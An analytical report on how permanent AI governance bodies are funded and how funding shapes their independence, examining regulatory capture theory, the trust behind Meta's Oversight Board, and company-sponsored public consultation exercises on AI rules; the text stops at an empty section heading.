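# How Permanent AI Governance Bodies Are Funded, and What Funding Does to Their Independence

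## What makes an AI governance body depend on whoever pays for it?

An AI governance body is an organisation that oversees companies developing artificial intelligence or helps set rules for how their models behave. Some of these bodies dissolve after a single inquiry, but a standing body makes decisions or gives advice repeatedly over years, so it needs a steady income for salaries, legal advice and computing power. That money may come from a government, a foundation, a group of members or a company, and the companies best able to pay are often the ones the body supervises.

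Existing funding arrangements differ. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The money sits in a trust, and the Board says Meta cannot take it back. The Board deals with content moderation and not with AI models as such, but it is an early case of a technology company paying for its own overseer. The British government gives £66 million a year to the AI Security Institute, a research organisation that tests leading models before release and sits inside a government department. In the United States, Congress funds the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) put CAISI's budget at $11.0 million. The legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that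 New York's new AI office will sit inside the state's Department of Financial Services under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, will cover the office's costs through a compulsory levy, with shares that the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes as pro rata. AI companies fund the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, through membership fees, and their representatives make up the board that oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*.

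### Independent on paper, and independent of whom

A body's formal independence comes from its legal documents, which may provide fixed terms of office or a protected budget. Its actual independence is whether it acts against its payer's interests when its mandate calls for it. The two often differ. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence, since some regulators act freely with little legal protection and others don't use the protection they have. Legal protection may still help. Research on European media regulators, reviewed in *The independence of media regulatory authorities*, points to a nonlinear link between formal and actual independence, because circumstances outside the law strongly affect how regulators behave.

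In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop note that an agency can be independent of regulated industries, civil society groups or the public at large, though they measure only independence from politicians. That is a sensible choice for political scientists, but a regulator that scores well on their measure may still be close to the companies it supervises.

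Companies, governments and donors each threaten an AI governance body's independence in a different way. A company wants lighter treatment of its own products. A government may want a national industry to succed, or may want to avoid an embarrassing finding before an election. A foundation usually has no product under review, but it may hold firm views about which risks deserve attention, and a body that depends on its grants will tend to study those risks first. A body that stops relying on one payer generally has to rely on another, so anyone who calls it "independent" needs to name the payer it is independent of.

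### Five tests for any source of money

Five questions bring out most of what matters about a funding arrangement.

1. Who fixes the amount? A payer that sets its own contribution has more influence than one that must pay according to a formula in a statute. Sometimes the decision passes through many hands: by Gates and Szakal's timeline, CAISI's money depends on a request from the Commerce Department, a White House review, separate drafts in the House and Senate, and a reconciliation of the two.

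2. For how long? A body's runway is the time it can operate on money it already holds. CAISI goes through the process just described every year. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, put the Oversight Board's horizon at the end of 2028.

3. Who can stop it? Taking money back and declining to give more are different acts, and an irrevocable trust prevents only the taking back. Governments have a further option, which is to close or reorganise the body itself. As of June 2026 CAISI still had no statute of its own, and a House committee had only just advanced a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

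4. What share does the largest payer supply? If ten payers contribute equally and one leaves, the body loses a tenth of its income. If there is one payer, it loses everything. The count can mislead, though, when the ten belong to the same industry and dislike the same decisions, and it is safer to count interests than names.

5. What conditions come with the money? Some conditions protect a body's purpose: the Oversight Board's trust may spend Meta's contributions only on the Board. Others steer it. Restricting money to purposes the payer has chosen is earmarking, and the line between a purpose and an earmark can be thin. The request to raise CAISI's budget to $28.0 million covers the testing of AI systems and also the "global adoption of American AI", and a tester with both jobs has some reason to go easy on American products.

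One bad answer can cancel out several good ones, so the answers can't be added up into a score. Money that nobody can take back does little for a body's independence if the body has a single funder and only enough money to last eighteen months.

### How money steers a body without an order

Suppose a body's money runs out in two years, and its only payer will decide next year whether to give more. Its members now face a ruling that would cost the payer heavily. Write *b* for the public benefit of the ruling, Δ*p* for the amount by which members think it lowers the chance of renewal, and *V* for the value of everything the body would do with the renewed money. Members who care about nothing except the public will still hold back whenever

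Δ*p* × *V* > *b*.

If a ruling is worth 5, the body's future work (*V*) is worth 100, and members think the ruling would cut the chance of renewal by ten percentage points (Δ*p*), the expected loss is 10. That is twice the value of the ruling, so silence looks like the responsible choice. This can happen without any threat from the payer, who may not even know about the case, because Δ*p* is only what the members believe. Members with the most faith in the institution assign the highest *V*, so dedication doesn't protect against this pressure and may increase it. A statutory funding formula pushes Δ*p* towards zero, and having several payers limits how much of *V* any one of them can remove.

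A similar argument appears in the literature on capture, a body's drift towards serving the firms it oversees instead of the public. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but backs off because firms threaten political or legal retaliation, rather than because they bribe it. Fear of non-renewal can make a body back off even when its funder makes no threat. The Oversight Board has reason to fear non-renewal. *Meta gives oversight board 13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (TechYes, 2026) relays a report by the newsletter Platformer that Meta had reduced the Board's funding earlier that year and might end it after 2028.

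Funding can also affect which cases a body takes on. Investigating a large developer takes months of specialist work and may end in court against a firm that can outspend the body many times over. The same money would pay for dozens of smaller cases, which look better in an annual report. Avoidance of large cases is hard to detect because supervisors have to choose what to look at, and a refusal to open a case leaves much less of a trace than a bad ruling. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, an article from the research organisation GovAI, argues for giving officials wide discretion and powers to demand information from AI companies, on the grounds that no other form of regulation would work, but concedes that such officials at times face limited accountability.

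Funding can also affect independence through staffing, though more slowly. Much of the expertise in frontier models sits inside the companies that build them, so a competent overseer will hire from those companies. The AI Security Institute's list of its leaders, for example, includes people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is not evidence of bias, and a testing body without such people would probably be worse. But the budget affects who joins and how long they stay. A body that can offer only two-year contracts employs people who must soon find another job, often with the firms they are examining. And where the funder also helps choose the members, it can pick people who already agree with it and so does not need to pressure them.

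Finally, a payer can give too little. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the Commission met the public's demand for supervision, while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He was describing limits that courts had set on the Commission's functions, but a small budget can have the same effect, leaving a body that satisfies critics but does little. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter records what one interested observer expected and is not direct evidence that the Commission took the railroads' side, a point that people who quote it tend to leave out.

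A body can also be underfunded without anyone intending to weaken it. In January 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The Center for Progressive Reform's *Old and New Capture* argues more broadly that agencies can fail even when their officials are committed to the public interest, because Congress, presidents and courts have piled procedural requirements on them over thirty years. Each new requirement takes up staff time, and if the budget stays flat, staff have less time for other work.

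### Capture: a strong claim and its narrowing

The best-known theory of why regulators end up serving industry comes from the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms can use the state's power to coerce. They might ask for cash, but new firms would enter the industry to share it, so existing firms usually prefer rules that keep rivals out, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

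Stigler argued that voters put up with this because political decisions bind everyone and require everyone to decide at once, which makes a vote on each issue far too burdensome. Voters therefore give representatives wide discretion. An informed public would have rejected the oil import quotas, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, but the public never voted on them, and the oil industry had every reason to follow the issue closely.

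Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads wanted to hold back a new competitor. Trucks threatened railroads most on short routes, so if railroads were shaping the rules, limits should have been stricter where the average rail haul was short. Across 48 states, each additional 100 miles of average haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected railroads more directly, allowing a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railroad station but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the railway.

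However, the same regression is evidence against the strong version of the thesis. Limits were also higher where farmers owned more trucks and where roads were better, and the three factors together explained only about half of the variation. This suggests that several interests, including the railroads, influenced the limits. The argument also doesn't depend on who funds the regulator, because firms gained favourable rules through legislatures, and a tax-funded agency can end up administering those rules.

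Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out, but the idea stuck to it. Carpenter and Moss think that later scholars applied it far too easily. Stigler had proposed to infer the purpose of a law from its effects. Nearly every regulation benefits somebody, though, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. Carpenter and Moss count something as capture only if regulation repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A scholar who alleges it should

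- offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry;
- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

This standard is hard to meet. Even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, which they consider the closest American case, they find industry action difficult to prove.

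They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture the public still gains from regulation, but less than it should, while under strong capture the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement. Capture can weaken rules and enforcement instead of shutting out competitors. They call this corrosive capture, and it is the more obvious worry for a body short of money. Cultural capture, a term they take from the legal scholar James Kwak, describes regulators who come to see problems as the industry does, perhaps without noticing.

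Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it excludes a body that softens its rulings out of fear for its budget while the payer does nothing, even though the public loses just as much. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, but they think it is more common to see capture where there is none. That seems fair for academic claims about past regulators, but the standard is less helpful to someone designing a new body, who wants to remove the dependence before anyone exploits it.

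### Why behaviour is hard to read

There is no accepted method for measuring either formal or actual independence, according to Irion and Ledger (2013) in *Measuring independence*, so researchers use proxies. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used data on who became chief executive of Western European regulators, which is relevant to independence from politicians but is little help in judging independence from companies. Opinions about whether a regulator has been captured are no better as a measure. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, used 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to argue that groups that lose a policy fight are more likely to call the process captured. Academics are not wholly outside the problem either, since universities increasingly rely on corporate and government support, as Daniel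 Carpenter observes in ProMarket.

The Oversight Board illustrates how much one can infer about a body's independence from its conduct alone. In October 2026 its co-chairs publicly criticised Meta for "recurring enforcement failures" around elections. Meta had removed political activists' accounts during protests in the United States, and had wrongly applied its fraud policies to the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Oversight Board (2026) issued this statement about five months after Meta had added money to the trust that funds the Board.

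The Oversight Board's public criticism of Meta shows that a body can criticise the company that pays for it, but not much more. A public statement doesn't oblige Meta to act, and a company may even gain from occasional criticism because it makes the oversight believable. Outsiders also can't see which subjects the Board considered and dropped. None of this is evidence that the Board avoided anything, but a board that was careful not to upset Meta could have published the same text as a fearless one. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that Meta implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations it received between 2020 and 2025, which could reflect real influence or a habit of asking for things Meta was willing to do.

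A governance body can be weak for reasons unrelated to its funding. After Brazil's 2022 elections, the Oversight Board called on Meta to publish measures of how well its election work performs, and in October 2026 the Board was still asking. Meta has promised to respond publicly to the Board's recommendations but not to follow them, and a larger or more secure endowment would not make them binding.

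Comparisons are stronger evidence of a payer's influence than single acts. If enforcement changes soon after the payer does, while the law and staff stay the same, money is a plausible cause. It is also a plausible cause when two reviewers with different payers reach different verdicts on the same product. Records of cases that staff proposed and their superiors dropped would be better still, but bodies seldom publish them. AI bodies have had few such episodes so far, far fewer than regulators of banks, medicines and auditors.

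## Did an irrevocable trust make Meta's Oversight Board independent?

The Oversight Board has a longer financial history than most overseers of technology companies. Since 2019 Meta, its only funder, has given it two very large sums, promised a smaller yearly payment, cut its budget and warned that the payments may stop. The Board's published legal documents show which powers Meta gave up and which it kept. Judging by these documents, the trust protects the Board for about as long as the money already in it lasts. Meta still decides whether to add more, and the Board needs Meta's agreement to work for anyone else.

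### The chain from Meta to the Board

Facebook, as Meta was then called, created the trust in October 2019. Its announcement, *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), presented the trust as a way to safeguard the Board's ability to make independent decisions. The company chose a Delaware "non-charitable purpose trust", which holds money for a purpose rather than for named people. According to an article in Business Law Today (2019), Delaware lets the founder of such a trust divide the trustees' work among several parties and alter, or sometimes remove, their ordinary legal duties if the purpose calls for it. The protection such a trust gives therefore depends on its terms.

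The Oversight Board (2026) publishes the current trust agreement, which was amended in December 2025. Meta, the settlor, created the trust and put money into it. A corporate trustee, which must be a bank or trust company, holds and invests the money, and up to six individual trustees decide how to use it. The trust owns Oversight Board LLC, which holds the contracts with Board members and hires the staff, according to the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025). The individual trustees automatically become the company's managers, and the Board's co-chairs join them as special managers. The Board had 20 members in July, when the Oversight Board (2026) last gave a count. Facebook picked the first co-chairs in 2020 and then chose the other founding members jointly with them.

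Meta has the least control over the Board's routine spending. The managers tell the corporate trustee how much to pay into the company and when, and Meta can't veto those payments, so it can't stop salaries after a ruling it dislikes. Meta does have to approve the trust's investment plan and sales of the trust's property, though it may give a single approval that covers all future cases.

Meta also tells the public that it can't fire Board members. The agreement bears this out. The company's managers decide whether to end a member's contract or refuse a further term, and the individual trustees must agree. (The managers and the individual trustees are the same people, so the second approval isn't much of a check.)

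Meta appoints the trustees. It also names their chair, whose vote breaks ties, and it can leave seats empty as long as three trustees remain. A first term lasts two years and each later term lasts three. Meta can order a trustee to resign, with or without a reason, during the last six months of any term and again at the start of each renewed term. The published agreement gives the length of that second window as "sixtwelve (612) months", apparently an unfinished edit from six to twelve. Depending on which number is correct, Meta can dismiss a trustee during 12 or 18 months of each three-year renewed term. Trustees earn $200,000 a year before adjustment for inflation.

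There is no sign that Meta has used this power to punish anyone. The six trustees named in an August 2023 amendment (Oversight Board, 2023) were all still in office when the agreement took its present form in June 2025. The power may still influence trustees, because they know when Meta can next use it.

Meta's role varies a good deal from one decision to the next:

| Decision | Who takes it | Meta's part |
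|---|---|---|
| Paying trust money into the Board's company | Trustees, acting as managers | None |
| Ending or not renewing a Board member's contract | Managers, with the trustees' consent | Indirect, through its choice of trustees |
| Changing the trust agreement | Trustees | Must consent |
| Changing the charter, which fixes the Board's authority | A majority of trustees and a majority of Board members | Must consent |
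| Forming a new company, or merging or liquidating the existing one | Trustees | Must consent |
| Moving money to another trust with a similar purpose | Trustees | Must consent |
| Filling an empty trustee's seat | Meta | Decides alone |

Meta can permanently give up any of these powers at any time by writing to the trustees, at no cash cost. The agreement's stated reason for the retained powers is to protect the trust's purpose. This is plausible, since a founder with no powers could do nothing about trustees who wasted the money. The same reasoning less clearly justifies a veto over the charter, because the trustees and the Board's own members must already both approve any change.

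### What Meta can't take back, and what it needn't give

Meta can't reclaim money it has paid into the trust. Even if the trustees decide that the trust can no longer fulfil its purpose, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression, which Meta and the trustees choose together.

One clause lets Meta demand any or all of the trust's assets in exchange for property of equal value. The trustees judge whether the value is equal and can order an independent appraisal, so Meta can't use the clause to drain the trust. The clause is there so that Meta counts as the owner of the assets for US federal income tax.

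The agreement doesn't require anyone to add more money to the trust, except that if the trust can't afford the insurance premiums for the company's managers, Meta must pay them. The trustees may send Meta a financial report and recommend a further contribution, but Meta decides whether to make one "in its sole and absolute discretion". The corporate trustee also sends Meta monthly financial statements for use in Meta's own accounts, so Meta knows how the Board stands financially even without the trustees' report.

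Meta has paid or promised money four times so far. It put in $130 million in 2019, and the Oversight Board announced a further $150 million in 2022. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to a Reuters figure cited in Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026). The latest payment was a top-up in May 2026. The Board didn't disclose the amount, but Platformer reported $13 million, as did heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*, which cites Reuters.

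The first three of these sums come to at least $370 million, but in April 2026 Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported that the Board had received "more than $280 million", which is the total of the first two alone. Either that figure was out of date or much of the 2024 pledge hadn't yet reached the trust.

If the first $280 million had to last from 2020 to the end of 2024, the Board spent at most roughly $56 million a year. The 2024 pledge was for at least $30 million a year, presumably for 2025 to 2027. At that rate, $13 million pays for a little over five months. It can cover all of 2028 only if the Board shrinks considerably or has other money for that year. Engadget reported that Meta had already handed over half of a "smaller tranche" for 2028. If the $13 million was the other half, the Board would have $26 million for 2028, somewhat below the old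 $30 million minimum.

As of early December 2026, the Board has about 25 months of funding left. A trustee who begins a renewed three-year term in January 2027 would still be in office a year after the money runs out. Irrevocability therefore doesn't change Δ*p*, the feared loss in the chance of renewal in the previous section's inequality. A ruling in 2027 can't cost the Board money that Meta has already paid in for 2028, but it might still affect funding for 2029. Only an endowment large enough for the Board to live on the returns would have removed that worry, and Meta never provided one.

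### How the money shrank

The Board's leaders saw the danger of relying on Meta's money early. By 2020, according to a 2024 report in the Sun Journal, its staff were pitching to other internet platforms that faced similar disputes over speech. Most declined, leaving Meta as the only funder. The Board completed more than 50 cases in 2023, more than in any earlier year, but it laid off staff in 2024. According to Platformer's *The Oversight Board prepares to shrink*, the Board would have to deliver on its mission before it could grow again.

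In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosen its rules on hate speech and give up most proactive moderation. Meta has sometimes asked the Board for advice on major policy changes, but Engadget reports that it didn't this time. Nick Clegg, the Board's most vocal supporter among Meta's executives, left the company the same year.

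In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly that year, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might pay nothing after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. The cut may not have broken the 2024 pledge, since $30 million was a minimum and Meta may have been paying more. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* notes that, according to the same report, ending all funding was not Meta's "preferred option", though it was unclear what the Board would have to change to get more money.

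Platformer's sources also said that Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board. Meta can weaken the Board this way without changing the trust. Users can appeal to the Board directly, but requests for advice on broad policy questions come from Meta, and a board that receives fewer of them has less work to show at the next funding decision. When Carozza, the Board's co-chair, announced the top-up in May, the announcement included a renewed promise from Meta to keep referring difficult cases. That promise is about as firm as the promises of money, because Meta could keep it by referring only a few cases.

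The timing does not show whether Meta cut the budget because the Board had criticised it. One of the Board's sharpest criticisms of Meta came in April 2025 and the cut followed in 2026, but so did the top-up. Platformer's account suggests other causes. Meta was moving moderation work from people to automated systems and looking for savings to help pay for its AI infrastructure.

If that account is right, the Board's main problem was Meta's fading interest rather than retaliation. Theories of capture describe a company that works to get something it wants from its overseer. Meta seems to have wanted the Board badly in 2019, when it was under heavy public criticism, and rather less by 2026, after changes in its strategy and some of its executives. Even a trust that holds a company to its past funding commitments can't keep it interested. Anyone planning to fund a standing body through one firm's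 goodwill should probably assume that the goodwill will last no longer than the executives who feel it stay at the firm.

### Looking for another payer

A second funder would do more for the Board's independence than a better clause in the trust agreement. AI companies are the obvious candidates, because their products now raise disputes about speech and harm much like the ones Facebook faced. Engadget reported that some of them had privately signalled interest in working with the Board, although none had said so publicly. In December 2025, Carozza called the discussions "really preliminary". Suzanne Nossel, a Board member, argued in print that Anthropic's AI model Claude needs the kind of oversight the Board gives Meta, but denied that this was a direct pitch for business. A former OpenAI researcher, who has less of a stake in the matter, cited the Board as an example of the independent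 governance that the AI industry needs.

The Board raised the idea with Meta in autumn 2025. By April 2026 Meta had not said whether it would agree to change the legal documents, as the plan requires.

The trust's purpose allows it to pay for the review of content on "one or more online platforms", and any American person or company may add money to it without asking Meta. But the passage on the Board refers only to Meta's content policies, and nobody can change the trust agreement or the charter without Meta's consent. Another company could therefore give the trust money, but the Board would have no authority to review that company's products. Platformer described a clean break in which the trust would create a new body to serve other platforms. That would also need Meta's consent, because the trustees can't form a company without it.

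Meta has agreed to such changes before. According to Engadget, it readily let the trust fund a new organisation that mediates content disputes in Europe. AI is a harder case because Meta competes with the companies the Board would like to advise. Board members have also received confidential briefings over five years on how Meta's moderation works, and Meta can reasonably ask what would happen to that knowledge if they went to work for a competitor. Meta could be delaying to protect its secrets or to keep the Board dependent, and the delay doesn't show which. Either way, Meta is the Board's only funder and can prevent it from finding another.

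In July 2026 the Board published research, which it can do without anyone's permission. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes the work as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. Research may eventually attract a client, but it doesn't bring in money by itself. It also creates a new conflict of interest, because the Board depends on Meta's money and is now assessing products in a market where Meta sells its own.

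### Rulings and criticism

The Board has published more than 200 decisions on individual posts and accounts, and Meta has committed to following them. In September 2026, for example, the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake, a realistic video made with AI. Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026) reports that the Board also ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a Muslim campaigner and made nine recommendations.

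The binding part of such a ruling, taking down two videos, is almost no burden to Meta. Rewriting its rules on deepfakes and the systems that enforce them could be a great burden, but that part is advisory and Meta is free to decline it. A long list of binding rulings against the company is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because Meta, which funds the board, has little reason to mind them.

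The Board's willingness to criticize Meta's strategy is a better test of its independence, and its record on fact-checking shows it at its most accommodating and its most combative. When Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace fact-checkers in the United States, the Oversight Board at first said that it "welcomes the news". It added an update once it learned that Meta was changing other moderation rules too. By April it was critical. The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* quotes its complaint that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", with no public information about any prior study of their effects on human rights.

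The first statement may have been deference, or the Board may have reacted before it knew how much Meta was changing. Its later conduct favours the second explanation. In March 2026 it warned that Community Notes, the system in which users write the corrections themselves, was no proper substitute for fact-checking. Tech Brew reports that the system produced about 900 published notes in its first six months in the United States, while professional fact-checkers in the European Union labelled roughly 35 million posts over the same period. Meta went on to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, and in September the Board objected again and urged it to keep the fact-checkers as well, as The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports. Zuckerberg had reportedly pushed for the new approach himself. If the Board were choosing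 its targets to avoid offending the people who decide its budget, it would have dropped this subject.

The dates allow a further check. Fear of losing money ought to have made the Board quieter while its budget was in doubt and bolder once it had been paid. No such pattern is visible:

- On 10 March 2026, before the top-up, the Board called on Meta to do more about deceptive AI content in wartime. It repeated the case in an article with the blunt title *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*.
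- On 28 May it announced the new money.
- On 4 June it criticised Meta's handling of account bans, which Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, summarises as "due process concerns". The Board's decisions can take months, so members had probably done most of this work before they knew whether the money would come.
- In October it issued its statement on elections. Meta blamed technical glitches, according to Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*.

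This list of criticisms is better evidence than any single statement because it covers the months before and after a payment. But it falls well short of an experiment. The larger decision, about money after 2028, was pending the whole time, so the Board always had something to lose. The list also includes only the criticisms the Board chose to publish.

Some observers think the Board has been lenient toward Meta, which funds it. Platformer ran the headline that the Board "gives Meta a pass on anti-trans posts" and suggested that the Board's independence might be waning along with its influence. That is possible, but the Board's stated purpose is to protect free expression, and a member who took that purpose seriously could vote to leave offensive posts up without considering the budget. To support the charge, a critic would need cases in which the Board departed from its earlier reasoning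 and Meta benefited as a result.

### How much Meta listens

Defenders of the Board most often cite how frequently Meta follows its recommendations. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) counts 326 recommendations that the company had answered by December 2025. MediaPost puts the implementation rate at 75%, or about 245 of them. Engadget, citing the Board, describes the same share more loosely, as recommendations that led Meta to agree to at least some changes, which counts partial concessions as successes. The rate also gives a small change to a label the same weight as a change of strategy. On fact-checking, where the Board asked for something Meta didn't want to do, the Board has mostly failed. The Board can't easily produce a better measure on its own because it needs data from Meta to find out what became of its advice, and Platformer notes that Meta isn't always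 forthcoming.

Defenders of the arrangement compare it with what other companies have done. Carozza credits Meta with accepting a level of independent public scrutiny "that other companies have not yet embraced", and Turner calls the Board an "industry-leading model". Both have an interest in saying so, but the comparison is fair. If the realistic alternative in 2019 was no outside review, two hundred decisions and a couple of hundred policy changes, some of them small, are a gain for users. The worst one could allege on this evidence is what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture.

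The gain was expensive, at about $1.4 million per decision ($280 million divided by 200 decisions). That figure overstates the cost of a decision, since the same money paid for the recommendations and some of it may have been unspent. Critics complain more about the pace. Users have sent the Board millions of requests, and it has answered a tiny fraction of them, often after months. A tighter budget will presumably make this worse, and if Meta then concludes that the Board is too slow to be worth paying for, the cuts will be part of the reason.

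After Meta's changes of January 2025, people also began to ask what the Board was for. Zuckerberg had once said that Facebook shouldn't settle so many important questions of speech and safety alone. Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies* contrasted that remark with the company's decision to make the changes by itself. Carozza answered that the Board was already working on the rewritten hate speech policy, though this meant reviewing the rules after Meta had made them.

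The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, accepts that the Board has meaningful independence but argues that its decisions have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. The trust agreement supports this even for decisions on individual content, which are commonly called binding. Meta commits only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" them, and the agreement sets no penalty if that intention changes.

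## Can gifts from companies and foundations pay for public oversight of AI?

Meta meant its Oversight Board to last, but when AI companies have paid to hear from the public, they have mostly funded one-off exercises in which a few hundred or a few thousand people say how AI should behave. Charitable foundations pay for longer-lasting work, much of it at nonprofits that test AI models and can turn down company money. But the next large increase in charitable money will probably come from shares in AI companies, which makes company money harder to recognise and refuse.

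### Companies that consult the public

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). Applicants chose policy questions from a set list, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, and the programme covered only how models behave. OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance then chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. The $1 million total would fund the Oversight Board for about twelve days at the minimum funding Meta pledged in 2024.

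Some of the teams' findings suggest that consulting people once isn't enough. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, and that some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. In one team's sessions, an average of 85% of participants backed a clause calling for regular updates to the chosen policy. These findings are a fair argument for a standing body. OpenAI responded by forming a "Collective Alignment" team of its own researchers and engineers.

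The team's main published exercise, in August 2025, concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts. OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of a separate AI model applying the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of pseudoscience. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier been trained on human preferences, which probably affected how it read the document.

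OpenAI chose the prompts and decided what to do with the resulting proposals. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of "principle or feasibility". Public input was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It did publish the data, so outsiders can check whether it ignored a strong majority on any point. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in the method.

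Anthropic gave its participants more freedom. In 2023 it ran a pilot called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence technology. They invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" on Polis, an online platform for large group discussions. People could vote on existing rules or write new ones, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). The partners then trained a model on the resulting "constitution", as the Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes.

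*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the project, starts from a growing consensus that developers should not be "the sole deciders" of how language models behave. Five of its seven authors worked at Anthropic. The company had no obligation to use the public's constitution in its commercial models, though it later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to Claude 3's constitution.

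Meta came closest to a repeated process. It worked with an existing institution, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, whose method gives participants background information and time to discuss an issue before they state a view. Meta's forum on generative AI had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. Democracy Technologies reports that they met in two online sessions, one on how chatbots should give guidance and advice and the other on how chatbots should interact with people. The Stanford team published its analysis in April 2024 as *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). Meta later held a second round.

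The Stanford lab then widened the format to several companies. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* names Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal as the first participants, and DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not among them. In November 2025, 503 people from India and the United States met in the forum to discuss AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives two guiding questions: how people should use AI agents, and where users see the most value in them. Neither question invites participants to say which agents a company shouldn't build, and a product manager might well ask the second for commercial reasons.

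None of these exercises bound its sponsor:

| Exercise | Who set the questions | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Teams, choosing from a supplied list | An in-house team |
| OpenAI collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | The partners, though participants could add rules | A test model and one principle in Claude 3 |
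| Meta's forums with Stanford | The organisers | A second round, then the industry forum |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | The organisers | Published results |

The organisers, like the Oversight Board, have reason to fear that their funding won't be renewed. The Collective Intelligence Project worked with Anthropic in 2023 and later advised the industry forum, and the Stanford lab worked on Meta's forums and then with a group of companies that included Meta. There's no sign that either held back because of this. The Stanford lab also has work that doesn't come from AI companies, including a poll in Taiwan about using AI to improve the integrity of information, so losing any one commission should matter less to it.

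Public consultation can still be useful to a company that wants to know what people think. It is a poor substitute for oversight, because the participants can't reopen the question a year later or find out whether the company did what it said. *Big Tech driven deliberative projects*, a notice on The Living Library, lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that have commissioned such work. In each case the company decides whether there will be another round.

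### Evaluators that refuse company money

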